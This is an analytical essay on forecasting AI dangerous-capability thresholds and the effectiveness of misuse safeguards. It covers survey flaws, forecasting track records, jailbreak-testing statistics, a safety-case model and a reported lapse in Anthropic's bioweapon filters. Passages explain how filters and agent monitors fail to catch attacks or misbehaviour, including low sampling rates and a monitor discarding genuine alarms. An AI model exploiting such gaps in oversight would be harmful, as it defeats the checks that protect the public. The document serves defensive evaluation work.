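One of Anthropic's two conditions is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate, and that automated research plausibly explain much of the doubling. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest it has seen over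 at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster.

"Double" has a precise meaning here, and it is a demanding one. Anthropic gives an example in which compute grows threefold in a year and the efficiency of algorithms also improves threefold:

3 × 3 = 9× effective compute in one year.

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81× effective compute in one year.

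Because progress multiplies from year to year, 18× would be about 1.3 times the normal rate, not twice it (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3).

Automated researchers can write better algorithms quickly, but they cannot build chip factories at the same speed. If compute still grew only threefold in Anthropic's example, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81×, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gives the same tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its first critical level for AI research. Anthropic's numbers are illustrative, so the match may mean little.

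An acceleration on this scale would also make the old safety margins run out sooner. A sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months at 9× a year, but less than five at 81×.

In July Anthropic said that its threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3× a year without AI tools but continues at 9× with them. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, since 9× in one year equals two years of growth at 3×. Anthropic doesn't count this because it is concerned about the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress in this case is steady. The change makes the threshold easier to judge, because an outsider can first check whether the rate has actually doubled and needs to argue about the causes only if it has.

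Several parts of the definition are still hard to score. Anthropic does not name the index that measures overall capabilities. The words "or expect" let the company declare the threshold met based on its own forecast, which may be wise for safety but gives a judge nothing to observe. Anthropic also gives no figure for the rate it "would expect", though it could write down that baseline now.

A developer could turn the definition into two predictions. It would first publish a capability index and the normal yearly gain on it, calculated from its last three generations of models. It could then predict, "There is a 20% probability that our best model's score will rise by at least twice the normal gain during 2027." The second prediction would be, "If that happens, there is a 70% probability that a named outside panel will attribute at least half of the extra gain to automated research." The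 panel would need to use judgement only in deciding how much of the extra gain came from automated research.

The main drawback is that nobody can measure a year's progress until the year is over, and by then the developer in Anthropic's example would have a model with 81 times the effective compute. Forecasts of earlier signs would be more useful as warnings. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

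### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The same review reports that by early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey questions and their problems.

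The most important question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Answering it already meant making a forecast, with a time limit and a rough condition. But the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The company used these answers to help argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, although people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers.

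Five of the sixteen participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

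METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-up could have biased the results, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. If those five misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, some of the other eleven may have misread it in a way that made the model look less capable, and those errors would have stayed in the data.

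The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Respondents first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table had them answer questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a free choice of percentage. Based on its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence.

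Percentages would be an improvement, but the question also needs an outcome that someone can observe. A checkable version, with invented details, might be:

"What is the probability that Claude Opus 4.6 will pass the following trial by 31 May 2026? An outside organisation draws 20 assignments at random from those that entry-level researchers completed last quarter. The model receives the same instructions, tools and deadlines as the researchers had. Engineers may spend up to two weeks adapting its software. The model passes if reviewers who do not know whether a person or the model did the work accept at least 16 of the 20 results."

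Anthropic would publish every first answer, with any revised answers beside it. It would also have to commit to running the trial, because after three months staff may have moved on to a newer model and have little interest in testing the old one. If the trial never took place, the company would report the forecast as unresolved rather than report that nothing happened.

The trial would still be an imperfect test of the threshold, because a researcher's job includes noticing which assignments are worth doing, and a model could pass and still be a poor replacement. A clear failure would be better evidence than a pass, and the survey was meant to rule the threshold out. METR objected more broadly that AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans set the direction, speeding up progress enormously without replacing everyone. A forecast about replacing staff would not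 capture this, which is a reason to ask about the pace of progress as well.

### What published reports say would change their conclusions

Developers usually announce conclusions like the one about Opus 4.6 in a model report, the document on testing that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers the reporting, but not the quality, of question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Two of its criteria directly concern prediction.

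Under one of the standard's criteria, a developer that says its model is below a threshold must at least state which results would have put it above. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered these conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider, so that readers can tell whether it changed them after seeing the scores. In the standard's invented example, a developer sends its conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, including that the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests, that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and that attackers get past its protections at least 40% of the time. The developer may change its interpretation later if it says so openly.

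The other criterion requires the developer to say how the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If the developer will release the model openly for anyone to modify, it must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. For full credit, the developer must explain the prediction and estimate when a model in the same family might reach a threshold or similar decision point.

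This is a less demanding standard than a checkable prediction. A developer can earn full credit by stating that its next model may be close to a threshold, without giving a probability or naming a judge. Even McCaslin and colleagues' numerical example, a 1.3× improvement on most tasks within three to four months, needs more definition. An improvement of that size would raise a score of 50% to 65%, but a model that already scores 80% cannot reach 104%.

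Reed and two colleagues, who all also worked on the standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied in part or in full, though not always the same one. No report met any of the other seven, which included concrete conditions for overturning the conclusion and full details of elicitation. Without these, an outsider can't tell what result would have changed the developer's conclusion or whether the testers tried hard enough to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic did better at forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues credit both with already saying how long they expected a model just below a threshold to stay there.

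The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. It seemed to them that reporting had been improving. They also accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. OpenAI had set indicative scores internally, and Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how the results would combine. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only that developers publish, in advance, an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than they expect. A developer could still depart from its list, but it would have to do so publicly, so readers could count how often it did.

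## How accurate forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been

Forecasters outside the AI companies have made the kind of dated, numerical predictions that the companies avoid, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with events. Most of the predictions underestimated how well AI would perform on tests or how soon it would reach a given score. But the forecasters expected AI to help beginners with laboratory work far more than it did in a controlled trial.

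### A virology test and a laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

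The participants then reconsidered this figure under thirteen hypothetical advances in large language models. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model could do this in early 2026.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and its partner SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 with the teams and found that it had matched them by April 2025, at least five years before the median forecast. Part of the error was in judging existing models, because the participants had no such comparison to consult and had to guess how good those models were before forecasting later ones. A developer can run the test before forecasting, so it should make smaller errors of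 this kind.

The median expert in the survey estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. No event has tested that estimate, and because it is for all the measures combined, it doesn't predict how well a company's own filters would work.

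Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how much LLMs would help novices in a laboratory trial, a question closer to the real danger. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells.

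Before the results came in, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people with only the internet and four with LLMs. With so few successes, it is still possible that the models helped a little. But the forecast for the LLM group was clearly wrong, since it implied about twenty successes.

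The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with LLMs. The superforecasters came closest, at 16%. The samples were small (17 virologists and 30 superforecasters), so this is weak evidence that general forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

Developers define their biology thresholds by how much a model would help a novice, but often estimate that help with written tests. In these two studies, forecasters underestimated how well models would answer questions and overestimated what novices could do with the answers. A developer could therefore predict its next model's test scores correctly and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

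The two surveys also give a rough check on conditional forecasts of risk. The earlier panel's median forecast for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3% before it considered any advance in AI, and 1.5% if an AI passed the test. o3 had already passed when Parry and colleagues asked a new panel about the risk in 2028, but that panel's median was 0.3%. The panels had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. Perhaps passing the test seemed more alarming when it was hypothetical. The 65 people who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%.

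### Three years ahead and one year ahead

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known outcomes.

The superforecasters had put the chance of models scoring as well as they later did at 9.3% on an AI test of mathematics, 7.2% on one of general knowledge and 20.1% on one of reading. The experts in each field had put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups did worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

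The tournament's participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also at least thirty times too high.

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict how advanced AI would be by the end of the year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

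| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking-competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
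| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating from Low to Medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy rating from Low to Medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating from Medium to High | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating from Medium to High | Medium | 40% chance | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

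The respondents forecast AI's abilities in research and mathematics well but underestimated the two abilities most relevant to misuse, hacking and help with weapons. They underestimated these even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Some of the error in the hacking forecasts arose because many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, which would attract scrutiny. These respondents were therefore forecasting disclosure as well as ability. Specifying an outside laboratory to run the test avoids this problem. The persuasion question could not be scored because OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025.

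The two groups answered different questions, and the AI Digest's respondents followed AI much more closely than a typical superforecaster would have in 2022, so the results don't show that one-year forecasts are reliable and three-year forecasts are not. Several weeks after the survey opened, the AI Digest also updated its reference figures to include o3, which had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. This made the FrontierMath score much easier to predict for anyone who answered after the update.

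A newer forecast soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel on AI, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In eighteen days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

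Individual forecasters have had similar experiences. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger who had made ten predictions in January scored them in August with help from two AI models. In each of five fields, the blogger had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. AI seemed to be reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in practical work such as planning a wedding.

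One of the blogger's 20% predictions was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The blogger had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, not the writing, and had to call the result ambiguous. A prediction that AI would produce a new theorem with a computer-checked proof would have left little room for dispute.

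### Extending the trend

A simpler way to forecast is to assume that the recent trend will continue. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat this rule, or even a rule that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the choice of questions favored these rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

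AI capabilities are a harder test for the rule because they move fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI presented this as a description of the past, but anyone can extend the line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162.5. Five months at the same rate gives a forecast for November of

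162.5 + 14 × 5/12 ≈ 168.

The November record was 174, which is 6 points above the forecast and about five months ahead of schedule. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, also gives 174 for the frontier. The thirteen models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all lie within about 2 points of a straight line fitted to their scores. Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points either way, so measurement error could explain part of the 6-point gap, but probably not all of it.

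Progress had suddenly accelerated once before. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The record was 130 in June 2024, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted about 137 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. A developer that bases its safety buffer on the recent trend should therefore allow for another sudden acceleration, for example by also stating the probability that progress will be twice as fast over the next year.

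A high index score doesn't guarantee good practical work, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### OpenAI's warnings

AI companies can test unreleased models, so their forecasts should be better than anyone else's. OpenAI has issued several warnings that outsiders can compare with what happened later.

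On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices make weapons. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf and was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The AI Digest's respondents had put the chance of such a classification during 2025 at only 30%.

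OpenAI's warning about cybersecurity also came true quickly. In November 2025, the company predicted in its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, it said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Eight weeks later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

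These warnings were accurate and probably useful, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI can forecast when models will cross thresholds. OpenAI gave no probabilities or dates, so the warnings would have been hard to prove wrong. It may also have been testing the models already when it wrote the warnings, and a warning issued a month before launch can be closer to a report on an unreleased product than to a prediction.

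OpenAI also decided when its own forecasts came true. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* and *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that each model met the definition of High but was treating it as High to be cautious. A forecast that OpenAI would apply High protections in biology by the end of 2025 would thus have been right, even if no model that year could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. Active Site's trial gives some reason to doubt that models from that summer could, though finishing three laboratory tasks is only part of making a weapon.

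The cybersecurity warning is more convincing because OpenAI published some of the evidence for it. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that pace, a safety buffer of 20 points would last about five weeks.

A few weeks' notice may be enough for the company itself. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biological protections into o3 by June 2025. But a few weeks is very little time for a government, or for a firm that sells synthetic DNA and would have to start screening its customers.

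OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity gave even less notice, because the model already existed. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. Its first High model in cybersecurity had come six months earlier, in February. If OpenAI needed the Astra tests to see that the model might be Critical, it probably could not have predicted in February which month this would happen, though it could have given a probability for 2026 as a whole.

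### What remains untested

Nearly all these results concern forecasts of what models can do. Most forecasts of the harm models will cause cannot be scored yet, and accuracy about capabilities may not carry over to harm. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. Excellent forecasts of test scores would therefore not show that a developer can be trusted when it calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low".

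The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains many such long-range forecasts, which its panel made in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters think there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031, so even an early test of these forecasts is probably years away.

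Some of the panel's nearer forecasts will also be slow to check because they depend on how fast AI progresses through 2030. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will probably publish the 2026 figure long before anyone knows which condition applies, so nobody can properly score either forecast until about 2030.

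The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both, so the suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, and the question is still open.

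## Predicting how well a mitigation will work

Mitigations are usually easier to forecast than capabilities, because testers can attack an existing filter before the forecast. But a sentence such as "our safeguards are robust" combines several claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

### Four claims in one sentence

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons protects people only if it runs on all the traffic it should screen (coverage). It must also stop dangerous requests, including disguised ones (robustness). When a dangerous request gets through, someone must notice (detection) and fix the gap before an attacker can make much use of it (response).

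Contests that pay people to break a filter measure its robustness but not its coverage (the share of traffic it screens), which can matter more. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it screens but runs on only 95% of traffic. If attackers spread their requests evenly across all traffic, about 6% will get through (1 − 0.95 × 0.99). Improving the filter to stop 99.9% of the dangerous requests it screens would only reduce this to 5.1%. In practice, an attacker who discovered which traffic was unscreened would send every request that way.

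Each claim therefore needs its own prediction. In the invented examples below, a named outside laboratory judges whether each prediction was correct, and the predictions no longer apply if the developer replaces the filter.

| Claim | Invented prediction |
|---|---|
| Coverage | "There is a 90% probability that, in every week from January to June 2027, the laboratory will be able to match all but 1,000 of our models' exchanges to a filter result or to a named user with an approved exemption." |
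| Robustness | "There is a 75% probability that, in a test in March 2027, at least half of 20 hired testers will need more than 60 hours to get full answers to eight of ten fixed questions." |
| Detection | "The laboratory will plant 50 imitation attacks in live traffic in April 2027. There is an 80% probability that our monitoring will flag at least 40 of them within three days." |
| Response | "There is an 85% probability that, within seven days of each flag, we will have blocked at least nine in ten of the methods flagged. The laboratory will confirm this by trying them again." |

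The laboratory can plant imitation attacks safely by using a harmless topic that the developer temporarily forbids. The response forecast covers only the attacks that monitoring flagged, so a developer that makes repairs quickly but notices few attacks would score well on response and badly on detection.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of stronger protections: access controls, real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, and rapid response to jailbreaks. These match the claims about robustness, detection and response fairly well. None of the four layers checked that the others were running on all traffic.

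### From testers' hours to yearly harm

A company that knows how long testers take to get past its filter must still decide whether that is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through this decision for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that releasing the model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year.

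The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). When the developer catches a tester, it tells them they would have been banned but lets them continue, because a real ban would slow the test. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban to the tester's total. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model had answered after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

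Converting effort into harm takes several more estimates. Experts judge how many novices will attempt an attack each year (a), how much harm a successful attack would do (D), how long novices will persist, and how the chance of success p(t) grows with the time t they spend. Then

expected yearly harm = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attackers).

Safeguards lower that average by using up attackers' time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, getting r answers from an unrestricted model takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time estimated from the tests. The novice has made the same progress either way, so if p₀ is the chance of success with the unrestricted model and p₁ the chance with safeguards,

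p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

The risk that the model adds is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm if the developer had released nothing.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten novices make an attempt each year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Of the novices, 60% give up after 30 days, 30% after 90 days and 10% after 180 days. Nobody succeeds within 30 days.

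| Situation | Success within 90 days | Success within 180 days | Average over all attackers | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.13% | 13 | – |
| Unrestricted model | 2% | 10% | 1.6% | 160 | 147 |
| Safeguards that cost one day of evasion per day of useful work | 0.5% | 2% | 0.35% | 35 | 22 |
| Safeguards that cost half a day | 0.9% | 4% | 0.67% | 67 | 54 |

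If the limit is 50 added deaths a year, the developer can release the model with safeguards that make attackers spend a full day on evasion for each day of useful work. If testers later find a way to cut that to half a day, the estimated number of added deaths exceeds the limit.

Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing after release and act before that happens. If the estimate is heading for the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They call the month arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation of someone suddenly publishing a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices still have a lot of work to do. A month would be too slow for attacks that take only a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

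This scheme includes a real prediction, because its tests must give an upper bound on the risk one month ahead. An auditor could compare each month's bound with the next month's estimate, as banks compare their trading losses with the losses they forecast. A good record would show that the developer can predict its own testers' results, but it would not confirm the estimated number of deaths, which also depends on expert judgement about attackers. The virologists who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial overestimated the success of novices with LLMs almost eightfold, and an error of that size here would make the expected harm wrong by the same factor.

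Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

Coverage has the least support in the safety case. The safety case cites only the developer's own procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, as evidence that they will stay in place. It does not consider an employee switching them off by mistake.

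### Measurements that can contradict a safety case

Makers of self-driving cars have a method for checking the claims in a safety case once the cars are on the road. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, a manufacturer writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, chosen so that a value beyond the limit shows that a particular claim is false.

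Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars give pedestrians enough room. It could count how often a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 30 kilometres an hour, and set a limit of once per million kilometres. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone, and the manufacturer must repair the cars or change its argument.

Many figures that companies could publish would fail this test. For example, no count of requests blocked as dangerous would contradict the claim that a filter works, because the count will rise if the filter improves, if more attackers arrive, or if the filter starts blocking harmless questions.

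For an AI model's safeguards, the developer can calculate some of the limits from the safety case. In the worked example, the limit for robustness is that attackers must spend slightly more than half a day evading the safeguards for each day of useful work, because with less than that the added deaths exceed 50. The limit for response is one month. For coverage, the developer could count exchanges that have neither a filter result nor an approved exemption. That limit should be close to zero, because the calculation assumes that every attacker faces the safeguards. To make a forecast, the developer then states in advance the probability that each measurement will stay within its limit.

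Detection needs a limit as well, and Anthropic has published some relevant measurements from monitoring AI agents inside the company. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an automated monitor first flags suspicious actions, and a second stage discards probable false alarms before staff look at the rest. The second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the genuine alarms. These results would count against a safety case claiming that staff would see most serious misbehaviour.

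### What a clean test is worth

A developer may test a filter many times and find no failures. If each of n independent trials has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely.

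A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. A developer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to claim 99.9% reliability, and about three million to claim a failure rate below one in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that later use will resemble them. Attackers who adapt break both assumptions. Suppose a company tests its filter on 3,000 dangerous prompts built with known tricks, and the filter blocks them all. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the filter's failure rate. But attackers vary a prompt until something works and then reuse it, so after the first success the next thousand requests may all get through. The test is good evidence that the filter blocks known tricks, but it reveals little about whether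 someone can invent a new one that works.

To answer that, the company should count testers instead of prompts. If 20 skilled testers each spend 100 hours on the filter and all fail, then n is 20 and the upper bound on the next tester's chance of success is 14%. After release, perhaps 1,000 equally skilled people will try. Even if each had only a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

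1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who succeeds can post the method online, which sharply raises everyone else's chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that there was at most a 5% chance of any of 1,000 attackers succeeding, the company would need about 60,000 testers to try and all of them to fail. So it makes more sense to forecast how long the first success will take.

Clymer and colleagues recognise that far more people will attack a model after its release, and that they will share what they find. Their testers may therefore search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. But their formulas treat attempts as independent, and their simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If one jailbreak helps every attacker at once, a year with several successful attacks would be more likely than if attempts were independent, even if the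 estimated yearly average was right.

The quality of the testers matters too. Based on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi concluded that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. If those other sources had found no new jailbreaks, the result would have been falsely reassuring. Such a result would be more informative if Anthropic met its goal of having internal testers who outperform its bug-bounty participants.

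The same arithmetic limits what a developer can detect by sampling. Anthropic's monitoring covers only a random 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. At that rate, a model would have to misbehave about 3/0.002 = 1,500 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

### The filters that were not running

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, in its latest Risk Report. The gap in coverage began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, and lasted eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people,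 but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent the conversations to reviewers, so coverage and detection failed together. If a developer estimates a 1% chance of each failure and multiplies the two, it gets a one in 10,000 chance of both happening. When a single switch controls both, that chance is close to 1%.

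Better robustness tests would not have revealed the gap, because anyone attacking the public product would have met a working filter. The hypothetical coverage forecast would have failed in its first week, since the contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day and the forecast allowed 1,000 a week. But if its wording had let the auditor accept the flag itself as proof of an approved exemption, instead of asking for a named user, the forecast would have come true.

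The gap was still open when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from the simpler chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included manual vetting of users exempt from the filters. In August, the company wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed the February rating from very low to low. Developers rarely correct an old assessment in public, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. However, neither rating has a number, so readers can't tell whether the company thinks it was wrong by a factor of two or twenty.

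After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people ask dangerous questions on purpose to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

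That conclusion is probably right, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. Finding no misuse in those 30 puts an upper bound of about 10% on the misuse rate, so up to about 35 of the 378 could have been real misuse. An attacker would have been hardest to spot among these conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff could have removed this doubt by reading the other 348. The search may also have missed dangerous conversations, and Anthropic could estimate how many by planting known examples and checking what share the model flagged.

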